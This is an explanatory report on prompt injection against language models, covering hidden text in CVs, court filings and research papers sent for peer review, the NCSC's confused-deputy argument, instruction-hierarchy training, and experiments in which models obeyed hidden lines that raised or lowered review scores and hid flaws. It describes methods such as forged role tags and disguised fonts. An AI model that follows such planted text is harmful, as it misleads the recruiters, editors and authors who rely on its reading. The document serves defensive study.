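# Trusting how large language models read their input in research, government and critical infrastructure

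## How language models read their input, and what it takes to trust them

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting how a given text is likely to continue, one fragment at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these models, and other organisations, called deployers, use them on their own documents. A journal may use a model to summarise manuscripts, a ministry to sort replies to a public consultation, and a power company to search maintenance records. Deployers use models largely because nobody has time to read everything, so in many cases no person reads the documents after the model does.

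How far a deployer can rely on the result depends on the model's competence and on who wrote the documents. Applicants, email senders and web page owners can write passages meant for the model and hide them from people. Since 2022, security specialists have used the term "prompt injection" for input text that makes a model follow the writer's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. Resistance to prompt injection is part of input-handling reliability, which is the degree to which a system's output depends on content relevant to the task and not on irrelevant wording, hidden text or planted instructions.

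### From file to answer

When a recruiter uploads a CV as a PDF and asks a model to score it against a job description, the recruiter sees the page as a viewer program displays it, but the model receives a converted version. According to *PDF support*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the system turns each page into an image, extracts the text separately, and gives the model both. For a web page, software usually takes the text from the page's code. A scanned letter has no stored text, so either a character-recognition program transcribes it or the model processes the image directly.

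Next, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with a list of numbers that the model can calculate with. Anthropic says a PDF page typically contains 1,500 to 3,000 text tokens, and the image of the page adds more. According to Stream's *Visual Intelligence in Claude*, a software vendor's summary of Anthropic's documentation, each image token covers a patch of 28 by 28 pixels, and the system shrinks large images before dividing them into patches. Fine print that a person could read by zooming in may therefore blur in the model's copy of the image, even where the extracted text still contains it.

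The application then joins the developer's standing instructions, the recruiter's request and the tokens of the CV into one sequence. This is the prompt, which is everything the model receives for one response. Markers called role tags show where the developer's text ends and where the user's message or a tool's output begins. The tags separate these parts only weakly, because the whole prompt is still a single continuous stream of tokens, as *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes it.

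The model uses the prompt to calculate a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the calculation again, until the answer is complete. The model processes every token with the same mechanism, attention, which lets the calculation at one position draw on the tokens at others. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) points out that nothing in this mechanism separates instructions from data, so a sentence in the CV can affect the score through the same mechanism as a sentence from the developer. If the system is an agent, meaning the model can call tools to send email, run code or change records, some of the predicted tokens are commands to those tools.

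Hidden text usually gets in at the extraction step, because extraction takes the text stored in the file, while a person sees the page as displayed. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists nine ways to make the two differ, including white letters on a white page, letters too small to notice, text behind a picture and text beyond the edge of the page. Extraction programs also differ in what they pick up. A common one skips text in a layer that whoever made the file has switched off, but Murray reports that ChatGPT still picks up that text. A deployer who checks files with one program may therefore miss text that the model gets from another. *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026), an article for solicitors, also lists document metadata and invisible characters as hiding places.

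Attackers can also reach a model through images and recordings. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, observes that builders of these systems commonly treat the output of character and speech recognition as neutral and pass it on without marking where it came from. He calls the result trust inheritance, meaning that a later component accepts an earlier one's output without checking it. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, warns that attackers choose images and other attachments in the hope that the software processing them has weaker defences.

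Murray's program compares the text extracted from a document with the text visible on the page, which the recruiter cannot do by eye. It finds a suspicious passage in the extracted text, draws that region of the page as an image, runs character recognition on the image and subtracts the result from the extracted text. Whatever remains is text that a person would not see. On a corpus of 3,402 documents, the false-alarm rate was about 0.092%, and Murray found real hidden instructions in CVs, preprints and theses. By default, the program looks only for passages that resemble ten sample phrases, so it can miss hidden instructions that are worded differently. The method also doesn't help with manipulative sentences in plain view.

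### Accidents, users and third parties

A model can misread its input even when nobody is trying to mislead it. For example, if an applicant forgets to delete a form's note on how assessors should mark a section, the note may shift the score. Schwarz found in 2025 that four models often inferred an intention from ambiguous input and acted on it without an explicit command. He worked alone, and developers have since replaced most of those models, so his tests are more useful as an illustration of the fault than as a measure of it in current models.

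Users can also cause misreadings through direct prompt injection, in which they type instructions meant to override the developer's, for instance to obtain data they have no right to. *AI Insights* distinguishes this from jailbreaking, which targets the model's general safety limits. Direct manipulation matters for reliance mainly when someone other than the user relies on the answer, as when an employee manipulates a model's summary and gives it to a manager.

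In indirect prompt injection, a third party without access to the system places text in content that the model will later process. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 post on the blog of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a hypothetical recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has treated data supplied by the recruiter as an instruction.

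Courts have already encountered hidden instructions to AI systems. Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden “Prompt-Injection” Text In Filings* recounts an August 2026 ruling against a plaintiff without a lawyer who had put tiny white text into his filings, telling any AI system to favour his side. The attempt failed because the Connecticut courts do not use AI to decide filings, and the judge rejected the motion after reading it on paper. He still withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, because the text was "aimed at whatever tool any reader might use". According to National Law Review's *You Can Use AI in Court. You Can’t Secretly Rig It*, the judge acknowledged using such tools himself, with his own checks, to prepare the decision.

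The hidden text might have failed against a model too. According to The Insider's Russian-language account, *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, a court employee spotted odd gaps in the documents, and the news site 404 Media then gave the motion to ChatGPT, which came out against it. When asked about hidden instructions, ChatGPT replied that it had noticed and ignored them, and that they were a reason to doubt the filer's good faith. In Brazil, Smith reports, a court's system flagged and blocked a similar passage. But these were crude attempts that came to light, and a successful one would have left much less to report.

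### Why the NCSC rejects the comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection tends to remind engineers of an older fault, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL and make the database run it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command with placeholders and supply the visitor's text separately. The database engine then treats that text only as values, whatever it contains.

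David C argues that a language model has nowhere to put a boundary between instructions and data. Executing commands and storing data are different operations in a database, so its designers could keep them apart, whereas a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Detection filters, special training and markers around the data are all attempts to add a distinction to a technology that lacks one, and he concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that SQL injection is. He is most critical of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction without limit.

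David C would rather have engineers think of a language model as a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that someone with fewer powers induces to act for them. An older NCSC post, summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Issues Cyber Warning Over AI Chatbots*, gives the example of a bank's assistant that can move money out of a customer's account. An attacker who can't do this directly might get the assistant to do it by injecting an instruction. Developers can repair this fault in conventional software. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he sees no equivalent repair for them, only ways to lower the risk and the damage.

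He therefore mainly advises putting fixed, conventional controls around what the system can do, so that a model processing a stranger's email has no more power than the stranger. Designs such as CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, build on that idea. This approach protects the bank customer well but does much less for the recruiter, whose system may have no tools at all. The recruiter is harmed by a wrong score, and limiting the model's tools won't stop it from giving a bad candidate a good mark.

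### Training a model to rank its sources

Developers respond to the NCSC that a model can learn the distinction even though it isn't built in. Eric Wallace and colleagues proposed this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights, and suggested levels of privilege like those in an operating system. OpenAI currently gives system messages the highest priority, followed by developer, user and tool messages.

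*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule exactly. It starts with all possible responses and applies each rank's instructions in turn, from highest to lowest. If some of the remaining responses satisfy a rank's instructions, only those are kept. If none does, that rank's instructions are ignored and the set stays the same. Lower-ranked instructions can therefore add to higher-ranked ones but cannot overrule them.

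To teach the rule to a smaller member of the GPT-5 family, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI built simple tasks whose outcome a short program can check. A second model wrote conflicting messages of lower rank, tried them on the model in training and revised them, while the training rewarded responses that followed the higher-ranked message. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the trained model with adaptive attacks, which an attacker adjusts to the model under test. The share of tasks on which the attackers succeeded fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, and to 7.1% when a second check screened the output. The improvement is large but falls some way short of a boundary that attackers cannot cross. When the researchers trained an attacking model against the finished one, the attacking model's success rate kept rising.

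Ranking sources helps only if the software around the model labels each one correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats correct labelling as a security requirement, because training gives more influence to any text labelled as privileged. This can easily go wrong with the CV, since the sample code in Anthropic's documentation puts a PDF and the question about it in the same user message. A model that ranked by role alone would then give the applicant's text the same authority as the recruiter's question.

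Even when a text is correctly labelled, a model may not treat it according to its label. Ye and colleagues examined models' internal states and found that they reflect how a text sounds more than which label it carries. Earlier, *Control Illusion* (2025) gave models pairs of contradictory demands, such as to answer only in English and only in French, and found that placing one in the system message did not reliably make models follow it. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) repeated the exercise with eight models. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for others the placement made no difference. In Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system message more weight. These tests use conflicts of format and style because a program can score the results, and whether models resolve dangerous conflicts the same way is an open question.

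Other researchers try to mark the difference inside the model. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) compares three ways to do this: using special marker tokens, adding an extra signal to each token at the input, and feeding signals into the intermediate layers. LLMON wraps every instruction and every piece of data in a typed block with its own identifier, and trains the model to carry out only the instructions named in an explicit call. All these methods still depend on what the model has learned to do with the marks. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the task as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

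In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) claim to prove that no training can completely separate instructions from data. They require that a model's decisions to refuse, use a tool or write to memory depend on the meaning of untrusted content and never on its encoding. They then consider how accurately any method could tell, from the model's internal numbers alone, whether a token came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted sources are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, ranges from 0, when trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of numbers, to 1, when the two distributions never overlap. Some error is therefore unavoidable if the distributions overlap at all.

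The proof establishes less than the paper's summary suggests. Overlap is obvious at the input, where a common word has the same numbers in an instruction as in a CV. The paper assumes, but does not prove, that there is also overlap deeper in the network, where context has altered the numbers and the decisions take shape. Its standard is also strict, since any shift in probability, however small, counts as a failure. The result is a reason to distrust claims of perfect prevention from training alone, but it does not show how often a given model fails. It also does not apply to systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that let an outside program decide whether a tool may be used. David C reaches a similar conclusion on more practical grounds.

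Training can make manipulation rarer and harder, and tests can measure this effect for attacks that people have already tried. However, training cannot guarantee a limit on how often an untried attack would succeed.

### Why manipulated error is different

Trust here means warranted reliance, in which a person depends on a system's reading for some purpose and has good evidence that the reading will be accurate enough for that purpose in actual use. Feeling confident is not enough, but the system does not have to be perfect. Suppose the recruiter has 1,000 CVs and the model misjudges 50 of them more or less at random. By checking 100, the recruiter will find about five mistakes, which is enough to estimate the error rate and decide whether it is acceptable.

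If three more applicants plant text in their CVs that gets them onto the shortlist, the error rate barely changes. A random check of 100 CVs will miss all three about 73% of the time. Unlike the other errors, these were chosen by applicants and placed where they would benefit. An accuracy figure describes such errors badly because it averages over all cases.

Accuracy does not even show which models are vulnerable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the model that Guo and colleagues trained scored 0.83 before and after the training. On OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection the same training took it from 0.44 to 1.00. A deployer who chose between the two versions by their science score would have seen no difference. (The perfect mark comes from a fixed set of attacks, so it is not immunity either.)

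Planted text that works on one deployer's system may also work on every other system that uses the same model, without extra work by the writer, so a second opinion from that model is not an independent check. Ordinary bias also repeats across deployers, and since most CVs contain no planted text, ordinary error may well do more harm in total. But an attacker can adapt to whatever the tests covered, while ordinary bias does not change in response to testing. Attackers also have more reason to try as more decisions depend on the model's reading.

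Hidden text is also hard to notice. A score raised by a hidden line looks like any other score, and a recruiter who opens the CV to check sees an ordinary CV. The Connecticut judge compared hidden text to a private approach to the court by one party, which the other side can neither see nor answer. The rejected applicants and the recruiter are in the same position. To discover the problem, the recruiter would have to assess the CV afresh, which is the work the model was meant to save.

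### Assurance and conformity assessment

Assurance means giving other people reasons they can examine for relying on a system. Its fullest form is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. For the recruiter, the argument might rest on comparing extracted text with visible text, testing the exact model in use against adaptive attacks, and having a person read every shortlisted CV. The argument can also fail, and David C says that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

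Conformity assessment is narrower. The maker or an independent body checks that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements, so the result is only as useful as those requirements. If they don't cover hidden text, a system can pass and still follow the line in the CV. What the assessor examined also matters. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that CREST, a non-profit body for the security industry, has launched a standard and accreditation for companies that test systems built on language models. An accredited company has shown that it can test competently, but its client's system may still do badly in the test.

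*AI Insights* notes that tests and safeguards rarely carry over fully from one model version to the next, or between vendors. After a supplier updates a model, the deployer therefore has evidence only about the old version until someone repeats the tests.

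## Hidden instructions in research papers sent for review

Before a journal or conference accepts a paper, it asks a few other researchers to judge the work, a process called peer review. The reviewing load is especially heavy in machine learning, where large conferences fill the role of journals in other fields. NeurIPS, one of the biggest, received over 21,000 papers in 2025. Many reviewers now let a language model do part of the reading. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the journal *Nature* in which more than half of researchers reported using AI tools in peer review, often against the rules. The verdict matters a lot to authors, who control everything in the file and can guess that a model may read it.

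### The preprints of July 2025

In mid-2025 a Japanese reporter selected all the text of a preprint, a paper posted online without waiting for peer review, and found a hidden line of white text instructing any AI system to write only a positive review. According to *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers* (Nair, 2026), the news outlet Nikkei Asia then reported 17 such preprints on 1 July, from 14 institutions in eight countries. All were on arXiv, a preprint server that computer scientists use heavily. Within a week, Lin had searched arXiv for likely phrases and counted 18 preprints with instructions in white or microscopic letters, described in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025).

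Ten of the 18 papers contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The instructions in the other three dictated most of the review, listing strengths to praise and trivial faults, such as the formatting of figures, to mention as the only weaknesses. Several papers used the same wording, which suggests to Lin that researchers were sharing templates. He found no such instructions on four other preprint servers or in published papers. His count is a minimum because he could find only the phrases he thought to search for, and he could not detect instructions that an author had deleted before posting the paper publicly.

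It is unclear whether any of these papers benefited from their hidden instructions. TechRepublic's *AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Only Positive Comments* repeats Nikkei's statement that none had been through formal peer review. But *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) says that leading conferences had accepted some of them.

Some authors called the practice inappropriate, and one planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended it as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI where the venue forbids it. That defence only applies where AI is banned, and venues' rules vary. Lin cites a count of the top 100 medical journals, of which 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. He adds that a trap works just as well with a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, whereas every instruction he found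 favoured the author. He classes the practice as a questionable research practice, a category below fabrication and plagiarism, partly because that label doesn't require proof of intent. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) was stricter and classed hidden instructions to models as research misconduct in its 2026 rules.

### Whether models obey

Collu and colleagues tested the instructions from the arXiv papers on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then free to ChatGPT users. They inserted the instructions into two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked GPT-4o for reviews in four different ways. The instructions did not measurably change the scores. One reason may be that GPT-4o gave the papers about 8 out of 10 even without the instructions, which left little room to raise the scores.

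The researchers then wrote their own instructions for three kinds of author. One wants to stop the model from producing any review, another wants to mark the review to prove later that a model wrote it, and a third wants a higher score. For realism, the researchers asked four academics at different European universities how they would ask a model for a review, and used those four requests throughout. They also ran the tests by hand in the ordinary chat interface, using 26 rejected papers and repeating each combination ten times.

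The average score GPT-4o gave rose from 7.9 to 9.8 with one wording and to 9.0 with another. The text meant to block the review worked every time, and the two kinds of mark appeared in 78% and 35% of reviews. In a smaller test with two papers, scores from OpenAI's o3 rose from 6.4 to as much as 9.4, while those from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from 7.2 to 8.2. Because of usage limits, the team tried only the blocking text on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and it worked in all 40 attempts.

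Much of this success came from the imitation role tags that Collu and colleagues put at the start of their planted text so that the model would take the instruction for part of the reviewer's own request. When they removed the tags, one kind of mark appeared in 5% or less of reviews of the two test papers, down from at least 90%. The arXiv authors had used no such tags.

But other experiments got large effects without any forgery. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, put a short remark in front of the text of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024, saying that the paper was very good and deserved high scores. GPT-5-mini, which had rated 54% of the papers favourably without the remark, then rated all of them favourably. When the remark was negative and equally short, GPT-5-mini and four other models rated none of the papers favourably.

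Three of Keuper's ten models, versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, hardly reacted to the hidden instructions. They also did not follow the review form in more than half of their answers, mostly because they gave scores that are not on ICLR's scale. Keuper speculates that a model that follows instructions precisely is also easier to manipulate. If so, a reviewer who picks the model with the most usable output may choose a vulnerable one.

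### Reviews that were too kind to begin with

When Keuper tested papers without any planted remark, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave favourable scores to 94% of them and Mistral Medium to 99%, although the request had told every model that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions. Human reviewers had given favourable scores in 43% of their first reviews. An editor can learn almost nothing from verdicts that are nearly always positive, whether or not they have been manipulated. Such verdicts also make an instruction to accept look less effective than it is, because few of them can still improve.

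Instructions to reject are therefore a better test of how much control a planted line has, though few authors would want one in their own paper. In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) hid such an instruction in each of 484 papers accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They wrote the instruction in English and used machine translation to produce Japanese, Chinese and Arabic versions. A Llama 3 model running on a laptop then scored the first 6,000 characters of each paper out of 10.

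| Language of the hidden line | Average change in score | Verdicts that changed | Verdicts that became harsher |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 98.3% | 88.0% |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 37.0% | 19.8% |

The researchers suggest that the model had not learned to follow instructions as reliably in Arabic, but their experiment can't rule out a bad translation or trouble extracting right-to-left text. The Arabic result still isn't reassuring, because adding the line changed more than a third of the model's verdicts even though the model evidently didn't follow it. The verdicts changed about as often for the better as for the worse, and the researchers had switched off the random element in the model's answers. They tested only one small model, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

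*Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 180 medical manuscripts, half preprints and half published. The researchers first asked each model for a verdict, then hid a line in white text arguing for the opposite. The verdict changed in 608 of 720 cases, or 84.4%. DeepSeek-V3's verdict changed every time, and Claude Opus 4's changed in 57.2% of cases. Claude also refused to review 19 manuscripts, citing the hidden text as an ethical violation. The study didn't rerun the models without the hidden line, so some changes may be ordinary variation between answers. Such variation can't explain DeepSeek's result, since it first accepted 98.3% of the manuscripts and then reversed every verdict.

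Tomazini and colleagues then warned the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript and to report it. The overall rate of changed verdicts fell only to 76.8%. DeepSeek reported the hidden line in 61.1% of manuscripts but still changed its verdict in 99.4%, so noticing an instruction does not guarantee that a model will ignore it. The warning seemed to help more with lines arguing for acceptance, the case that worries journals most. Across the four models, these lines changed 58 of 77 verdicts without the warning and 31 of 77 with it. Lines arguing for rejection changed 550 of 643 verdicts without the warning and 522 with it. The acceptance group is small, and Claude accounts for much of the improvement.

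### What happens to the criticism

A changed score matters less if the review still lists the paper's faults. Choi, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI reviews do so in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models*, a study in the medical journal *JAMA Network Open*. They made four versions of one urology paper, one without flaws and three with flaws planted in the methods, the results or the discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini each reviewed every version 30 times with a hidden line that praised the article and recommended acceptance, and 30 times without it.

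With a neutral request, recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100% for all three models. The models could also recommend revision, so the initial 0% does not necessarily mean rejection. Average scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose from 2.50 to 5.00 for Gemini, from 3.14 to 4.85 for GPT-4o mini and from 4.00 to 4.99 for Claude. A stricter request that encouraged criticism did not change the recommendations of Claude and Gemini. GPT-4o mini no longer recommended acceptance, but it proposed only minor revisions for every version, flawed or not. In an informal test by Lin, however, a model ignored the hidden text when he explicitly asked for a negative review.

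The models found every planted flaw in 18.9% of reviews without the hidden line and in 8.5% with it. For flaws in the methods, the rate fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. So a reviewer who discards the score and keeps the list of weaknesses still gets a worse list. But the models were poor at finding flaws even without the hidden line, and they found all the flaws in the results or the discussion in fewer than 0.5% of reviews either way. These figures come from one paper that tested three small models, which their makers have since replaced.

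### Models from 2026

Li and colleagues tested newer models and disguised the instruction better. They took 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025 and altered a font inside each file. A font links each stored character to a shape on the page, and the altered font displayed the characters of an instruction as something like a copyright notice. A person sees the notice, but a program that extracts the text gets the instruction. Twelve models reviewed each paper with and without the instruction. The researchers took the papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the instruction and counted how many reached 8 or more with it.

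| Model | Date of version | Low-scoring papers raised to 8 or more, range across the three conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63–71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 63–69% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 25–68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0–8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0–5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 0% |

The developer evidently matters more than the release date. OpenAI's models improved a great deal within two years, as the older GPT-4o mini had let through as many as 94% of the low-scoring papers at one conference, but the newest Gemini model in the test did no better than its predecessors. GPT-5.4's resistance is also narrower than the table suggests, because Li and colleagues used a single blunt instruction. When they varied its wording and position on Gemini 3 Flash, the results changed considerably. They did not adapt the attack to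 GPT-5.4, which an author could do in a few evenings.

The bias towards acceptance also persists, although no longer in every model. The conference had rejected about a quarter of the ICLR 2025 papers in the sample. Without hidden instructions, Gemini 3 Flash gave 87% of the whole sample a score of 8 or more. GPT-5.4 gave only 4% such a score, and it rated ICLR papers about half a point below the human reviewers on average. An editor who doesn't know which model produced a score can't tell whether an 8 is unusual.

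### Conferences that set the trap themselves

In 2026 the organisers of ICML used hidden instructions, as authors had done, but to check whether reviewers were keeping a promise not to use language models. The organisers had let reviewers choose between a strict policy, which banned language models, and a permissive one, which allowed them as an aid. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy ended up under the strict one. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers checked the reviewers under the strict policy.

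The method comes from *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah. For each paper, a program drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any model to use both in its review. The chance of drawing a given pair is below one in ten billion, so a review that contains both phrases almost certainly came from a model that had processed that file. A person then read every suspect review to check whether the reviewer had noticed the hidden instruction and mentioned it.

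The organisers found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. Many ICML reviewers serve in return for having their own paper considered, and the conference rejected the papers of those who broke the rule. It rejected 497 papers in this way, about 2% of all submissions, which also penalised the reviewers' co-authors.

Agarwal and colleagues admit that the trap is easy to avoid and mainly catches people who upload the PDF and paste in the answer. The true number of violations is probably much higher than the number caught. Rao and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024 involved some help from AI.

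In the organisers' tests before the deadline, most frontier models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. In the same year, GPT-5.4 resisted nearly all of Li and colleagues' attempts to raise its scores. A likely reason for the difference is that using two odd phrases does not conflict with a request for a review, whereas giving undeserved praise does. The ranking of sources that OpenAI trains into its models allows harmless additions. If developers ever teach models to ignore every instruction inside a document, the conferences' trap will stop working.

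### The risk of accusing the wrong person

ICML's organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under the strict policy at 0.0001. This figure is credible for coincidental matches because the phrases were random and the pairs of phrases were rare. It depends on both features, which other conferences may not copy.

NeurIPS, which forbids reviewers to upload papers to chatbots, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the telltale phrases included "The claims of the paper", which any reviewer might write unprompted. To avoid wrongly flagging reviewers, the method would need to rely on several such phrases together or on other evidence. Outsiders can't check its error rate because the organising committee declined to discuss the details, which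 would make the method less effective.

Authors can also come under suspicion. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, had eight NeurIPS papers to review and found a hidden instruction in one after converting the PDF to a Word document. He assumed that the authors had planted it and rejected the paper. He reversed his decision after finding an instruction in a second paper and reading a discussion among other reviewers online. Auer suspects that other reviewers have made the same mistake without correcting it. The committee says that it tells reviewers who report an instruction not to penalise the paper, but this doesn't protect papers whose reviewers never contact the committee.

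Auer objects more broadly that a trap "presumes bad faith" and damages a system that depends on goodwill. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same instruction in all four papers she was reviewing and in the conference's copy of her own. She calls the trap a poor mechanism and says reviewers are being blamed for larger problems in peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared the method with NeurIPS, replies that it works and that researchers showed "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted reviews.

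Shah's argument is the stronger one where reviewers have explicitly agreed not to use a model, as at ICML. The harm to authors is a separate problem, which organisers could easily reduce by telling reviewers in advance that the conference may have added any hidden text they find. This would warn off some of the reviewers they hope to catch, but ICML's trap was public knowledge for almost the whole review period and still caught 506 reviewers.

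### What a journal can check

Lin recommends that submission systems compare the text extracted from a file with the text visible on the page, as Murray's program does. This should expose even the altered font, because the page shows a copyright notice where the file contains different text. But it is hard to decide which differences matter, because character recognition often misreads equations and figure labels. A journal that investigated every mismatch in a scientific paper would probably have too many false alarms to handle.

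If the journal looks only for suspicious phrases, authors can disguise them. Collu and colleagues split some of the words in their instruction with hyphens and replaced letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones. GPT-4o still followed the instruction in 79% of attempts, compared with 93% for the plain version. The check also covers only the file the journal received, so it does not protect a reviewer who gives a model the arXiv copy instead.

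A journal that runs its own model can avoid part of the problem by first converting each page into an image. In Keuper's tests, white and tiny text reached ChatGPT. It also reached Mistral's character-recognition service when the service received the PDF, but not when it received page images. The journal has to do the conversion itself because it can't count on a supplier to do it. Keuper found that Google's Gemini website did not pick up the hidden text and concluded that it probably worked from images, but weeks earlier Collu and colleagues had got Gemini 2.5 Flash to confirm a hidden word and raise its scores. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, a preprint based on 5,600 trials, reports that Gemini followed hidden instructions in 86% of cases and ChatGPT in 78%. Using images has drawbacks, because character recognition makes mistakes and very faint text may survive the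 conversion.

Disclosure rules govern people's conduct but don't check or change the submitted file. ICLR requires authors and reviewers to say when they have used a language model and holds them responsible for what it produced. Editors can then read the disclosed reviews with more care. But this depends on honesty, and the 506 reviewers at ICML had already broken an explicit promise.

Most of these researchers want a person to make the final decision, but how much protection that gives depends on what the person has read. An editor who reads three reviews, one of them pasted from a manipulated model, is relying partly on tainted evidence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is more careful. Since its 2026 conference, every paper gets an openly labelled AI review, without a score, in addition to the human ones. Leaving out the score is sensible because Keuper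 found large shifts in scores and hardly any in the models' summaries of the papers. The list of strengths and weaknesses can still be slanted, as Choi and colleagues found, and only someone who has read the paper would notice.

None of this addresses persuasion in visible text. The lines that Keuper and Choi and colleagues planted were little more than praise with a request attached, and the same lines in black letters would pass every comparison of extracted and visible text. Authors hide such lines because a human reviewer would laugh at them, but subtler versions would look normal. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models were 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that the authors had disclosed. An author who writes a frank-sounding paragraph about two harmless limitations may therefore supply most of the model's criticism, without hiding anything or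 breaking any rule.

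## Research conclusions that change with the wording of a prompt

Social scientists often turn large collections of text into numbers. To find out whether one party's manifestos lean further right on economics than another's, a researcher can have every sentence labelled as left or right and then compare the parties. Trained assistants or paid online workers traditionally do the labelling, but a language model can do it far more cheaply by following a prompt the researcher writes. Unlike the manuscripts with hidden instructions, these texts contain nothing planted to mislead the model, but the labels still depend on which model and wording the researcher chooses.

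### How a few labels can decide a result

In an invented example, a researcher has 1,000 social media posts, 500 by supporters of party A and 500 by supporters of party B, and asks a model to mark the hostile ones. With the first prompt, the model marks 150 of A's posts (30%) and 120 of B's (24%). A standard test gives this six-point gap a p value of about 0.03, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 3% of the time if the groups did not really differ. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

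The researcher then rewords the prompt, and 30 labels change. Fifteen of A's posts lose the label and fifteen of B's gain it, perhaps because A's supporters swear more, B's are more sarcastic, and swearing counts for less under the new wording. Now 27% of each group's posts have the label, so the difference has vanished, even though the labels for 97% of the posts are the same under both prompts. If the 30 changes had been split evenly between the groups and between gains and losses, the gap would have stayed at about six points.

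With groups of this size, each changed label can move the gap by 0.2 points, so 50 wrong labels can move it by up to 10 points. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even a model with 95% accuracy can badly bias a later analysis if its errors correlate with the variables under study.

### Re-running published studies

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Hovy and colleagues (2025) measured how often such choices lead to a wrong conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, all with existing human labels, on topics including party manifestos, hate speech and misinformation. They reused earlier researchers' prompts where they could and had a model paraphrase them, so that every task had at least five prompts. Eighteen models, from very small ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o, then produced 13 million labels.

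The researchers used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis compared how common a label was in two parts of a dataset, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They ran each regression twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

GPT-4o did best. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, its labels produced one in 26% of cases. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed it in 4%. If both kinds of case count equally, 31% of the conclusions were wrong. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, got 50% wrong, hardly better than the 53% that random labels would give. These rates are averages over all the prompts, so they estimate how often a researcher who picks one reasonable prompt in good faith and runs the analysis once would reach a wrong conclusion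 by accident.

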